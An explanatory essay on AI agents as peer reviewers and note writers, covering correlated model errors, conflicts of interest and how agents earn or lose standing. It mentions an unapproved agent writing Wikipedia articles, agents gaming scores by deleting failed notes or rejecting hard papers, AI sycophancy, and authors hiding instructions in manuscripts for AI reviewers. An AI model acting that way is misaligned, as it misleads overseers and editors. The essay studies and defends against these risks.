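At AAAI-26, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI reviews cost less than $1 each and took less than a day in total. They contained no score or recommendation, and the conference did not replace any human reviewers with them.

In a voluntary survey afterwards, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. About 2,000 of the 5,834 responses concerned AI reviews, and those respondents knew they were rating an AI.

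The committee members' answers are the best guide to how much the reviews helped with decisions. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. This is good evidence for adding an AI review, but Biswas and colleagues did not test removing the human reviews.

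Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University go further, claiming in an October 2026 working paper that AI reviews are now better than the best human ones, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. They run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before submission to a journal. They had Claude Opus write a matching review for each of 134 human reviews from the service, which covered 124 papers. Another model, GPT-5.5, compared the reviews in each pair and preferred the AI review every time.

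Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases, or 26 of 30 verdicts if each editor judged all ten. King says he expected the study to justify human reviewing, and the result is awkward for his own service, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain it.

Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges never saw the papers, so they could compare how the reviews read but not whether they were right. AI judges also tend to prefer AI writing, and the study included no placebo test to separate style from substance, such as having a model rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their content and seeing whether the judges still preferred the AI reviews. The judges scored reviews against a fixed list of criteria, which rewards covering everything, whereas a good human reviewer may concentrate on the one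 problem that matters. Musgrave developed this critique partly by giving the working paper to Claude Opus 5.5, so he clearly finds AI reviews useful, but he does not accept them as a substitute for human judgement.

The first objection is the most damaging. If the second reviewer agent's report on the footbridge article had been one of the reviews in the study, it would have looked competent, with a clear verdict that the source supported the claim. A judge who didn't have page 41 would have had no reason to mark it down. The editors' verdicts do show that AI reviews can impress experienced readers, and ten pairs are enough to make that worth following up. To support replacing human reviewers, King and Worthington would need to show that editors make better decisions with AI reviews, for example on papers with planted errors.

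### Sound papers and important ones

Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for Agents4Science, found the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. The AI reviewers had already given those papers high scores on a rubric that included significance and originality. At AAAI-26, the most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI review system judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The system also found fewer planted errors in significance than in any other category.

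A plausible reason for this weakness is that little of what makes a result important is in the manuscript. Importance depends on what a field already knows, what it is stuck on and what its members will do next, whereas a calculation can usually be checked on its own. James Zou, who co-organised Agents4Science, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* that some of AI's subjective assessments border on sycophancy, and that people must make the final editorial decisions.

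Critics also worry that AI review will make science as a whole more conventional, as Nesseler predicts in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* (2026). King and Worthington share the concern and cite studies showing that AI tends towards conventional and majority ideas. A single reviewer with this tendency does little harm, but if thousands of journals use a few similar models, an unusual paper could meet the same objection wherever it is submitted.

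Human reviewers also misjudge importance and reject unusual work, so the critics still need to show that people judge papers better than agents do. The evidence from the two conferences is suggestive, but neither followed papers for long enough to see which ones proved important. To reduce the harm from poor judgements of significance, Törnberg proposes admitting any sound paper and using those judgements only to rank papers and guide readers to them. MoltJournal follows this rule. An agent with conventional taste could then rank a good paper too low but could not keep it out.

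Lund's complaint is about soundness, which agents ought to be best at judging. The company can't excuse the mistake by saying that editorial judgement is subjective.

### Why three agreeing reviewers may be worth little more than one

Journals use several reviewers partly because one may catch what another misses. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, formalizes this intuition. If each voter is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Adding more agents therefore helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

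Here is a toy model. Three reviewers each give the wrong verdict on 10% of papers, and the journal follows the majority.

- If their mistakes are independent, exactly two of them err together in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases, and all three in 0.1%. The majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases.
- Now suppose that in 60% of cases all three share one verdict, as if a single reviewer had voted three times, and that they are independent in the other 40%. The majority is wrong in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.8% = 7.1% of cases.

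The second panel is only slightly better than a single reviewer, whose error rate is 10%. The gap between the two panels is even larger when all three reviewers agree. A unanimous verdict is wrong about one time in 730 if the panel is independent, and about one time in 15 if it is the second panel. An editor who sees three identical verdicts cannot tell which kind of panel produced them.

The figure of 60% is an assumption, but real models can be about that closely linked. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with a known correct choice. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.6 in the toy model and 0 for independent errors. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

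A standard formula converts this correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. This number measures how much independent evidence their votes contain, so it does not directly predict how often the majority will be right.

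Larger panels do not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. By the same formula, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges on the main dataset. All nine were wrong on 51 of its 1,000 items; if they had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

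Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may occasionally be defensible. Human annotators share errors too. By the same measure, Kohli estimates that they are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, well above the models but far from perfect independence.

The same pattern appears in law, which matters for agents that judge disputes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote had no way to identify which model was right.

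None of this contradicts the wide disagreement at Agents4Science. Reviewers can disagree about how generous to be and still overlook the same flaw.

Only one reviewer agent checked sources for the footbridge article, so there was no second opinion on the sentence about Lund. If the company had used three source checkers with independent errors, each with January's 15% miss rate, a majority of them would have missed about 6% of wrong citations. But all six misses in January came from reading summaries. Three copies with the same habit would have missed the wrong citations in the same six articles, tripling the cost of the check without catching more errors.

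### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also affect how models judge one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

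The team then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge scored weaker models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges scored stronger models too low, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. Kim and colleagues also cite a study by Goel and colleagues from the same year that found a similar bias in judges towards models like themselves.

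A model can show this kind of favouritism without loyalty or vanity. A reviewer agent that shares a model with the author's writing assistant may pass a false claim because both assess it as correct. It may also object to a correct claim that goes beyond the model's knowledge. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect on whole articles is uncertain.

Agents4Science could have tested whether AI reviewers favour work from their own model family. GPT models helped to produce 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude models each helped to produce a third, so all three reviewers judged work from their own families. Bianchi and colleagues do not report whether any reviewer showed this bias, but the conference has published its papers and reviews, so others could check.

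### Conflicts of interest among agents

Conflict-of-interest rules for people mostly address motives. A reviewer may want a friend's paper to succeed, so she should not judge it. With agents, it helps to consider the operator's motives separately from the model's tendencies.

If one company operates all the reviewers, it can instruct them to be lenient, perhaps because it earns money from each article or wants to publish its own work. The Agentic Journal of Political Science bars reviewer agents that share an owner with an author, which deals with the most obvious case. At *Structures in Service*, a single company runs every agent in the chain. It may have no bad intentions, but no outsider would notice if it relaxed the rules for a favoured author.

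A shared model is a problem even if the agents' operators have never met. Declarations of interest do not reveal it, because each operator can truthfully say that it has no connection with the other.

An agent that judges its own work has both problems. If the editor agent at *Structures in Service* handled Lund's complaint, it would be reviewing its own acceptance with the same model and much the same instructions, and might again conclude that the source supports the claim. The company's interest in avoiding an expensive mistake could also have shaped those instructions.

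Funding for tests can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI sponsored AAAI-26 and donated the computing credits for the conference's AI reviews. A favourable study of AI reviewing is useful to a company that sells AI models, though that does not invalidate the results.

### Text that tries to sway the reviewer

Authors can include messages to the AI reviewer in a submission, such as a request for a favourable verdict, and may hide them from human readers. This can work because an agent receives both its instructions and the manuscript as text, and does not always distinguish between them.

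Agents4Science scanned all 315 submissions for such text and found attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two of them. It accepted neither paper. The scanner may have missed other attempts. Before an agent reads a paper, a journal can also remove anything a human reader would not see, and it can limit what the agent can do based on a single document.

This is more serious when reviewer agents share a model, because a trick that works on one will probably work on the others. An attacker can then deliberately produce the unanimous wrong verdict seen in the toy model, so two favourable reviews from one model offer little protection against a manipulated paper.

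Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. Some respondents at AAAI-26 feared that authors would write to please the AI instead of improving the science. An author with access to the journal's model could keep revising a paper until the review was favourable. King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official prompt. Authors would use it to get an AI review, which they would submit with their response. The editor could then run a second AI review with private prompts. This would make it harder to tune a paper to the reviewer, though an author who knew the model could still make a good guess.

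### What the remedies cost and whether they work

Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before that reviewer sees the others'. He presents these recommendations as hypotheses to test, and other studies provide some evidence on each.

Using several model families is cheap if a review costs about a dollar, although the journal must then test and maintain each model. The gain from changing supplier alone may be small. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Mixing strong models with weaker ones increased independence more. Adding five small, publicly downloadable models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more independent panel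 can still be less accurate if too many of its members are wrong. On the same 400 cases, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second, harder set of 300 cases, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

Giving more weight to accurate judges does not solve the problem either. The weighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers, to find out which mistakes they share. The company's 40 test articles were such a set. Running a candidate second checker on them would have shown whether it caught the six that the first one missed.

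Sealing first judgements stops reviewers from copying one another and has few drawbacks beyond some delay, but it can't remove errors that reviewers would make on their own. The judges in these experiments voted without seeing one another's answers, and their errors were still strongly correlated. Sealing also postpones useful questions, such as which page the source checker opened. A sensible compromise is to record the first verdicts, then let the agents question one another and keep both the original and revised verdicts.

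Gans (2026) points out in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that an AI report can change what human reviewers investigate even if they receive it only after submitting their reviews. Reviewers who know the AI will check the statistics may not check them themselves. Gans proposes that journals randomly vary who receives the AI assessment and compare how much reviewers disagree, which they could do without knowing how good each manuscript really is.

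Requiring different operators makes it harder for one company to control the result. But it also means finding willing operators, waiting for their agents, sending them confidential manuscripts and checking that two accounts do not belong to the same person. There seems to be no direct test of whether this improves decisions, and one finding gives reason to doubt it. In the main experiment by Hossain and colleagues, judges with different styles of prompt shared errors about as much as judges with the same style. Using two operators may therefore help little if they only write different instructions for the same model. It could help much more if they give their agents different evidence or tools.

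For *Structures in Service*, the best use of the money would have been a simple program that fetched page 41 and searched it for the name "Lund". The search would have found nothing, which would have given the editor agent a reason to stop. A third reviewer agent that read the inquiry's summary would probably have agreed with the second.

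## How an agent's standing is earned and withdrawn

Suppose that after reading Hanne Lund's letter, *Structures in Service* stops trusting its second reviewer agent, which checks sources. Replacing it with an identical agent would change little, as an earlier section explained, except that the new agent would start with a clean record. Before the company can usefully withdraw an agent's standing, it has to decide what that standing belongs to.

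### The model, the version or the operator

A model's behavior affects every agent that runs on it. If the model tends to misattribute statements, as the provider warned, all three of the journal's agents may do so. But how well an agent works also depends on its instructions and tools. The January test measured one model with particular instructions and a particular search tool, and an instruction to open every cited page might have produced a very different result.

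Some agents combine models. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes an agent that writes corrections to posts on X. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a correction and drafted it, so the agent's record is weak evidence about either model used alone.

An accuracy record therefore belongs to a specific combination of model version, instructions and tools. If the provider updates the model, the January result describes an agent that no longer exists, and the new one could be better in general but worse at checking citations. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, avoided this problem with another agent on X by leaving its code, settings and models unchanged for the four weeks they measured it. Few operators will want to wait that long between updates.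 A more practical policy is to treat an updated agent as a new applicant, which can requalify quickly if the operator has kept a set of test cases.

The operator stays the same through all these changes. It picks the model, writes the instructions and, like the company in January, decides whether to keep using an agent with a known fault. It makes sense to score each version of an agent, but to grant permission to the operator and withdraw it from the operator. Otherwise an operator whose agent loses its standing can register another.

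### Why a new name has to cost something

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They modelled players who keep meeting new partners and can freely change their names. In each meeting a player can cooperate or cheat, and cheating brings a larger gain in the short run. If everyone treats newcomers as well as established members, a player can cheat, change names and return as a newcomer without losing anything.

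Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built a record. A cheat who drops a bad name then has to start again as a newcomer. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, which is the social cost in the title of Friedman and Resnick's "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms". An entry fee works in a similar way but keeps out people without money. The paper also suggests an identifier that each person can obtain only once, from an intermediary that keeps the person's real name private.

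AI agents make the problem worse because an operator can copy an agent with everything it has stored and change only the name, whereas a person who starts again under a new name loses contacts and time. The dues should therefore fall on the operator, and they should exceed what the operator could gain from bad behaviour before anyone noticed it.

An agent's name also needs protection from theft, because its good record doesn't help readers judge its next post if someone else may be writing it. 404 Media reported in early 2026 that an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let anyone take control of any agent there and post as it.

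### How AI writers get into Community Notes

X's Community Notes feature adds corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's, and a note appears publicly only if its ratings satisfy a formula. AI agents have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but people still do the rating. When X announced this, it promised that agents would have to earn the ability to write notes and could lose it, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*.

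Miller and his co-authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. They describe the rules as they stood in June 2026:

1. The operator registers an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The account must not already belong to a Community Notes contributor.
2. The agent writes trial notes, which nobody rates. X runs three automatic checks on the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. The last check uses ClaimOpinion, a small model that predicts from past ratings whether people will find a note helpful. At least 30% of the trial notes must score higher than the weakest fifth of successful notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth.
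3. After admission, the agent's daily quota depends on its hit rate over the previous 14 days. This is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all the notes that count. Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict do not count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.
4. A better record also gives the agent more posts to choose from. To get beyond the smallest feed, it must have written at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% rated unhelpful. For the largest feed, its helpful notes must also outnumber its unhelpful ones by at least 100 over 90 days.

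The entrance test is fairly easy to pass. A note's link has to work, but the page it leads to need not support the note, so the four-page summary that misled the journal's source checker would have met the requirement. Operators can also run ClaimOpinion, the software that marks the test, on a draft before submitting it, as Li and Bakker did. Of the 65 accounts that began the trial, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check, 13 never finished their 50 notes, 15 passed but published nothing, and 32 went on to publish.

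Human raters then judge the notes, and this test is harder to pass. Among human-written notes that count by the same standard, 10.4% end up rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. The hit rate is the difference between the two, 1.4%. An AI writer with the record of an average human would therefore never move beyond the smallest feed.

An agent loses standing gradually too, as its quota shrinks and it loses access to the larger feeds. Because the hit rate covers only two weeks, old successes soon stop counting. The short window also suits agents whose operators keep changing the model, since an earlier version's results drop out quickly.

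The weak point is that X attaches standing to an account rather than to its operator, and opening a new account takes a phone number, which is easy to supply. Li and Bakker ran several accounts, and a bug once let two of them write notes on the same post. SpaceXAI also runs several. None of these operators appears to have wanted to deceive anyone, but one that did could abandon a failing account and continue with the others.

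### How the formula rewards agreement between opponents

Raters can mark a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The formula tries to predict each of these ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings, and the rater term measures how generous a rater is. The rater factor represents the rater's viewpoint, which the software infers from past ratings. In practice, it is negative for raters who lean left and positive for those who lean right. The note factor measures how far a note appeals to one side. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after the formula accounts for generosity and viewpoint, and X uses it as the note's score.

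In a simplified example, two notes each receive ratings from 90 people with a rater factor of +1 and 10 with a factor of −1. The overall mean is 0.4, and the rater terms are zero because all the raters are equally generous.

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the ten | Plain average | Note factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bridging note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.4 |

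For the one-sided note, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the larger group and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the smaller one. This note has a higher plain average than the bridging note, but only a quarter of its score. Adding another hundred raters from the larger group would hardly raise the one-sided note's score, because the formula would count their high ratings as an effect of viewpoint.

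The real software also penalises large terms when it fits the formula. A note with few ratings has too little data to overcome the penalty, so its score stays near zero even if everyone who saw it liked it.

An agent therefore can't earn standing on X just by pleasing the majority. But the formula measures agreement between opponents, who can agree on something false. A true note that only one side accepts will stay hidden. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of genuinely helpful notes.

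### What the AI writers have achieved

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined the 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. In Li and Bakker's study of their own agent, however, X displayed 13.1% of the agent's notes, compared with 18.0% of human notes on the same posts.

The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. R Street's comparison favors AI writers because they choose from posts that users have already flagged, where a correction is more likely to succeed, while humans write about anything they like. In Li and Bakker's study, when an agent and a human wrote about the same post, the human usually wrote first. The agent's notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, so the penalty for few ratings hurt the agent more.

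Individual ratings avoid some of this distortion. On the scale from 0 to 1, moderate and left-leaning raters scored the agent's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. All three groups seem to have found the agent's notes at least as good as human ones, but a system that depends on agreement between left- and right-leaning raters benefits less from this advantage than the average suggests.

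Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary, a reason given in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In some of these cases, an agent had carefully fact-checked a joke. Agents can evidently be good at verifying claims but poor at deciding which ones need correcting. The conference reviewers in the previous section were similarly better at finding errors than at judging importance.

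Some evidence suggests that the quotas restrain weak writers. Among notes that reached a verdict, two AI accounts had success rates of 31.6% and 46.2%, compared with 68.5% for the average human. They wrote only 101 and 217 notes, while each of the seven busiest AI accounts wrote more than 2,000. The quotas may have limited their output, or their operators may have lost interest.

### Wikipedia approves one task at a time

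Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, mostly for repetitive jobs such as correcting common misspellings. On the English edition, an operator must apply for each new task to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, and explain what the bot will do and how fast it will edit. Other editors can comment. The group normally orders a short trial, inspects the edits and then approves or refuses the task.

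The bot edits from its own account, which must identify the operator, and the operator must answer for the bot's edits and repair any damage. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or runs without approval. This handles the problem of easily replaced names better than X does, because an operator who abandons a failed bot must apply to the same volunteers to run another.

The trial is mainly useful for catching gross faults. An agent that makes fifty edits without an error could still have an error rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. That is usually acceptable for a spelling bot, whose rare mistakes are easy to see and undo, but less so for an agent that writes biographies.

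Wikipedia has closed most of this route to AI writers. In March 2026 the English edition prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, though editors may still use them to copyedit their own writing and to translate from other language editions. An agent therefore cannot qualify to write articles through a trial, however accurate it is. The ban protects volunteers, who would otherwise have to check text produced much faster than they could read it, but its editors will learn little about which agents they could have trusted.

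Around the same time, editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been writing Wikipedia articles without bot approval. The agent's blog later carried a complaint that editors had asked who was running it instead of whether its edits were correct. The complaint has some merit if the edits were sound, but the operator's identity still matters because someone has to stop the agent and clean up if its later edits are bad, and the editors could not rely on the agent to do either.

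### MoltJournal makes reviewing the price of publishing

Because agents can easily take new names, MoltJournal, Petter Törnberg's experimental journal, ties standing to persistent operators instead of to their agents. It also records which model produced each contribution, so an observer can trace a pattern of errors to a model.

Törnberg is particularly concerned about free-riding. Every manuscript creates work for reviewers, but researchers gain more from writing papers than from reviewing them. Among human scientists, this problem has been manageable partly because professional norms encourage reviewing and partly because papers take so long to write. Agents have no such norms and can write papers very quickly. Törnberg proposes "evaluate-to-publish", under which operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions and spend them on submissions. If each paper needs two reviews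 and one editorial decision, for example, an operator might have to supply 20 reviews and ten decisions before submitting ten papers.

Human contributors to Community Notes have faced a similar requirement. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reports that, when the site was still called Twitter, contributors had to earn a score of 5, mainly by rating other people's notes, before they could write their own. X's AI writers earn their standing by writing notes instead.

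If agents earn credit by reviewing, the newest and least tested unfortunately have a strong reason to judge other people's papers. Törnberg acknowledges that operators may also submit superficial reviews or collude, and suggests reviewing the reviews. It would take less work to start newcomers on manuscripts with planted errors, so that a careless review would harm nobody and the journal could score it immediately.

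Törnberg ties an editor agent's authority to its performance because the agent may have systematic biases or favour a particular operator. The agent should hold authority only while its recorded decisions justify it. Independent appeals, covered in a later section, are supposed to catch problems that the performance measures miss.

Törnberg discloses that he designed and runs MoltJournal. His article explains the journal's rules but doesn't say how many submissions or reviews it has had, or how many editors have lost their authority. MoltJournal is therefore evidence that such rules can be written into software, but not yet that they improve decisions. Törnberg proposes to test the rules by giving similar groups of agents the same work, including manuscripts with known errors, under different rules.

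| System | Who holds the standing | What earns it | What reduces or ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | The account | 50 trial notes, then good ratings from people who usually disagree | A falling hit rate, which cuts the quota and closes feeds |
| Wikipedia | The operator, for one task | Approval after a trial | A block, or withdrawal of the approval |
| MoltJournal | The operator | Adequate reviews and sound editorial decisions | Spending credits without earning more; poor performance as an editor |

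### How long a clean record has to be

*Structures in Service* is too small to have thousands of raters, so it would have to rely on audited decisions, which a better or independent check has scored right or wrong. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that the editor agent gets fewer than 1% of its decisions wrong. It must audit 299 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row would be 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. If the company finds one error, it needs 473 audited decisions in total, and if it finds two, it needs 628.

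This is a lot of work for a small journal. The overseer's queue held 31 decisions in the week of the footbridge article, and at that rate 299 decisions would take almost ten weeks to accumulate. If each audit took half an hour, auditing them all would take her about 25 weeks at six hours a week. The provider might well update the model in that time, and the count would then have to start again.

A standard of no errors also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of making 299 decisions without a mistake. The company would do better to admit agents provisionally on weaker evidence and watch them closely.

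### A running score for suspension

To watch an agent, the company needs a rule that responds quickly when its work gets worse but tolerates an occasional mistake. One method from industrial quality control is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The company first chooses an acceptable error rate, say 2%, and an unacceptable one, say 8%. It then keeps a running score for the agent:

- An error adds 1.39, the natural logarithm of 8/2, because errors are four times as common in an agent with the unacceptable rate.
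- A correct decision subtracts 0.06, because correct decisions are slightly more common in a good agent. The exact figure comes from the logarithm of 92/98.
- The score never falls below zero, so an agent cannot save up credit from a long good period to cover later mistakes.
- The company suspends the agent when the score reaches 3.

Suppose the company had audited 24 of the editor agent's decisions around the time of the footbridge article, with the following results.

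| Audited decision | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Correct | 0 |
| 6 | Wrong | 1.39 |
| 7–16 | Correct | 0.79 |
| 17 (the footbridge article) | Wrong | 2.18 |
| 18–23 | Correct | 1.82 |
| 24 | Wrong | 3.21, suspended |

Two errors cannot suspend an agent that starts from zero, since they add only 2.78. Three errors will suspend it if no more than 19 correct decisions fall between the first error and the last.

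If the company audits every decision, an agent that is wrong 8% of the time will make about 48 decisions on average before being suspended, which takes less than two weeks at this journal. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time will make about 810, which takes roughly six months. Good agents will therefore be suspended from time to time, so a suspension should lead to an investigation before anyone concludes that the agent is bad. Auditing one decision in ten would reduce the work but let the less accurate agent continue for nearly 16 weeks and make about 39 wrong decisions.

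The result also depends heavily on what counts as a decision. In January the second reviewer agent missed 15% of wrong citations. If one article in ten contains a wrong citation, the agent would let one through in only 1.5% of articles, which is within the 2% limit, so a score based on ordinary articles would rarely suspend it. But all 40 articles in the January test contained an error, and six misses and 34 catches produce a score of at least 6 × 1.39 − 34 × 0.06 = 6.30, in whatever order they come. If the company had applied the same rule to the test, it would have suspended the agent before the footbridge article arrived.

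The company should probably keep both scores, because a checker's job is to catch errors, and its easy successes on sound articles are weak evidence that it can. It should also make an exception for serious harm. The running score gives a false accusation the same weight as a wrong unit of measurement, and the company should not wait for three false accusations before acting.

### Restriction, re-checking and return

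An institution can start with a penalty milder than suspension. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Törnberg draws on, studied communities that share resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. She found that the lasting ones tend to begin with mild penalties and increase them for repeated or serious offences. A mild first penalty keeps an honest human offender willing to cooperate. Since it is doubtful that agents respond to penalties, as an earlier section discussed, the main advantage of starting mildly with them is that the institution limits the damage while it finds out what is wrong.

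At *Structures in Service*, a score of 2 could mean that a person must approve every article that accuses somebody. The editor agent would have reached that score with the footbridge article. At 3, the agent would stop accepting articles, though it might still sort submissions.

The company must then review earlier decisions. A rough place to start is the last time the running score stood at zero, which is a standard estimate of when the agent's work began to deteriorate. In the example, that is after the fifth decision. But this estimate assumes the work was once better. The source checker may have been reading summaries from the beginning, in which case the company should search its logs for every claim the agent approved without opening the cited document. It should review accusations against living people first.

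Next, the company must find out how far the fault extends. The editor agent accepted the footbridge article partly because the source checker misled it, so suspending only the editor agent would leave that cause in place. The company could run the same cases with the same instructions on a different model. If the errors disappear, the original model is the likely cause, and every agent that runs on it becomes suspect for that kind of task. If they persist, the instructions or the search tool are the more likely cause.

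Removing every agent on a faulty model would stop all three of the journal's agents at once. The company could reduce the disruption by removing them only from tasks the fault affects, since a model that confuses names may still be reliable at checking units. A journal that accepts outside reviewers would also need to know which model each one runs on, but the forms at the Agentic Journal of Political Science do not collect this for each review. R Street could not identify the models behind most of the AI writers on X, so outsiders would struggle to trace a shared fault there.

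A suspended agent should be able to return once its operator has fixed the cause. It should first pass the cases it failed before and some new ones, since the operator may have tuned it to the old test. It could then start with a score of 1.5 instead of zero. Two errors in its first 23 decisions would suspend it again, while 25 correct decisions in a row would bring its score down to zero. New agents should also start at 1.5. If they started at zero, an operator would do better to re-register a suspended agent as new than to repair it.

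### Gaming, conformity and power

All of these rules give operators a reason to raise an agent's score instead of improving its work. SpaceXAI's own agent on X, the Community Writer, favours posts that one of its components predicts will receive a successful note. Another component tracks the ratings of the agent's proposed notes and deletes those that seem unlikely to succeed. Both components save volunteers' time, which Miller and colleagues give as their purpose. But a misleading post with few readers may never get a note, and if deleted notes didn't count towards the hit rate, a writer could raise its standing by deleting its failures. An institution should count withdrawn decisions in an agent's record.

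An editor agent can avoid publishing errors by rejecting anything difficult. If the company audited only published articles, the agent's record would improve as it turned away sound but complicated papers. The audit therefore has to include rejections, even though only the rejected authors are likely to notice when a sound paper is turned away.

Törnberg warns that performance measures can encourage conformity. The danger is serious if agents are scored on agreement with other reviewers. If a third reviewer agent had opened page 41 and objected that the page named a different engineer, it would have been right, but its score would have fallen because it disagreed with the source checker and the editor agent. Scoring agents against audited facts avoids this problem for questions with a factual answer. Judgements of importance may have no such answer, which is a good reason not to base an agent's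 authority on them.

The R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones. This is reassuring, because a formula that rewards agreement between opponents could have produced writers that avoid controversy. The AI writers may still have chosen the easier political posts.

The growing share of notes written by a few large operators is harder to dismiss. In the months after the launch, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June the Community Writer alone produced 52% of the notes that raters judged helpful. By then the dominant operator was the company that owns the platform, although Indicator had described the AI contributors as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

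The rules contribute to this, since doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the quota by ten. But they do not especially favour early entrants, because a newcomer with a quota of 50 notes a day and a hit rate of 10% could meet the requirement for the largest feed in about 20 days. Resources seem to matter more than early entry. The Community Writer uses a version of Grok with extra training based on Community Notes data, while X forbids users of its interface from training or fine-tuning such models on X's content. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer faces the same admission test and quotas as everyone else, which is true but does not remove its training advantage.

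Human raters still decide which notes appear, so they can reject a dominant writer's slanted notes. But if that writer consistently overlooked a subject, the gap would not show up in the ratings, because raters only judge notes that someone has written. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI writers, so other writers do not always fill the gaps. X could limit each operator's share of notes, counting all its accounts together, and reserve some posts for newcomers. Journals could do the same with review assignments, and make editorial authority expire unless the operator earns it again.

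*Structures in Service* concentrates power more simply, in one company that operates the agents, chooses the error rates, arranges the audits and saves money whenever an agent stays in service. The company had enough evidence to suspend its source checker in January but chose to wait until April. A running score would have made that choice harder to overlook only if someone outside the company, or at least the overseer, could have seen it.

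## What human overseers can catch, and how they gain and lose standing

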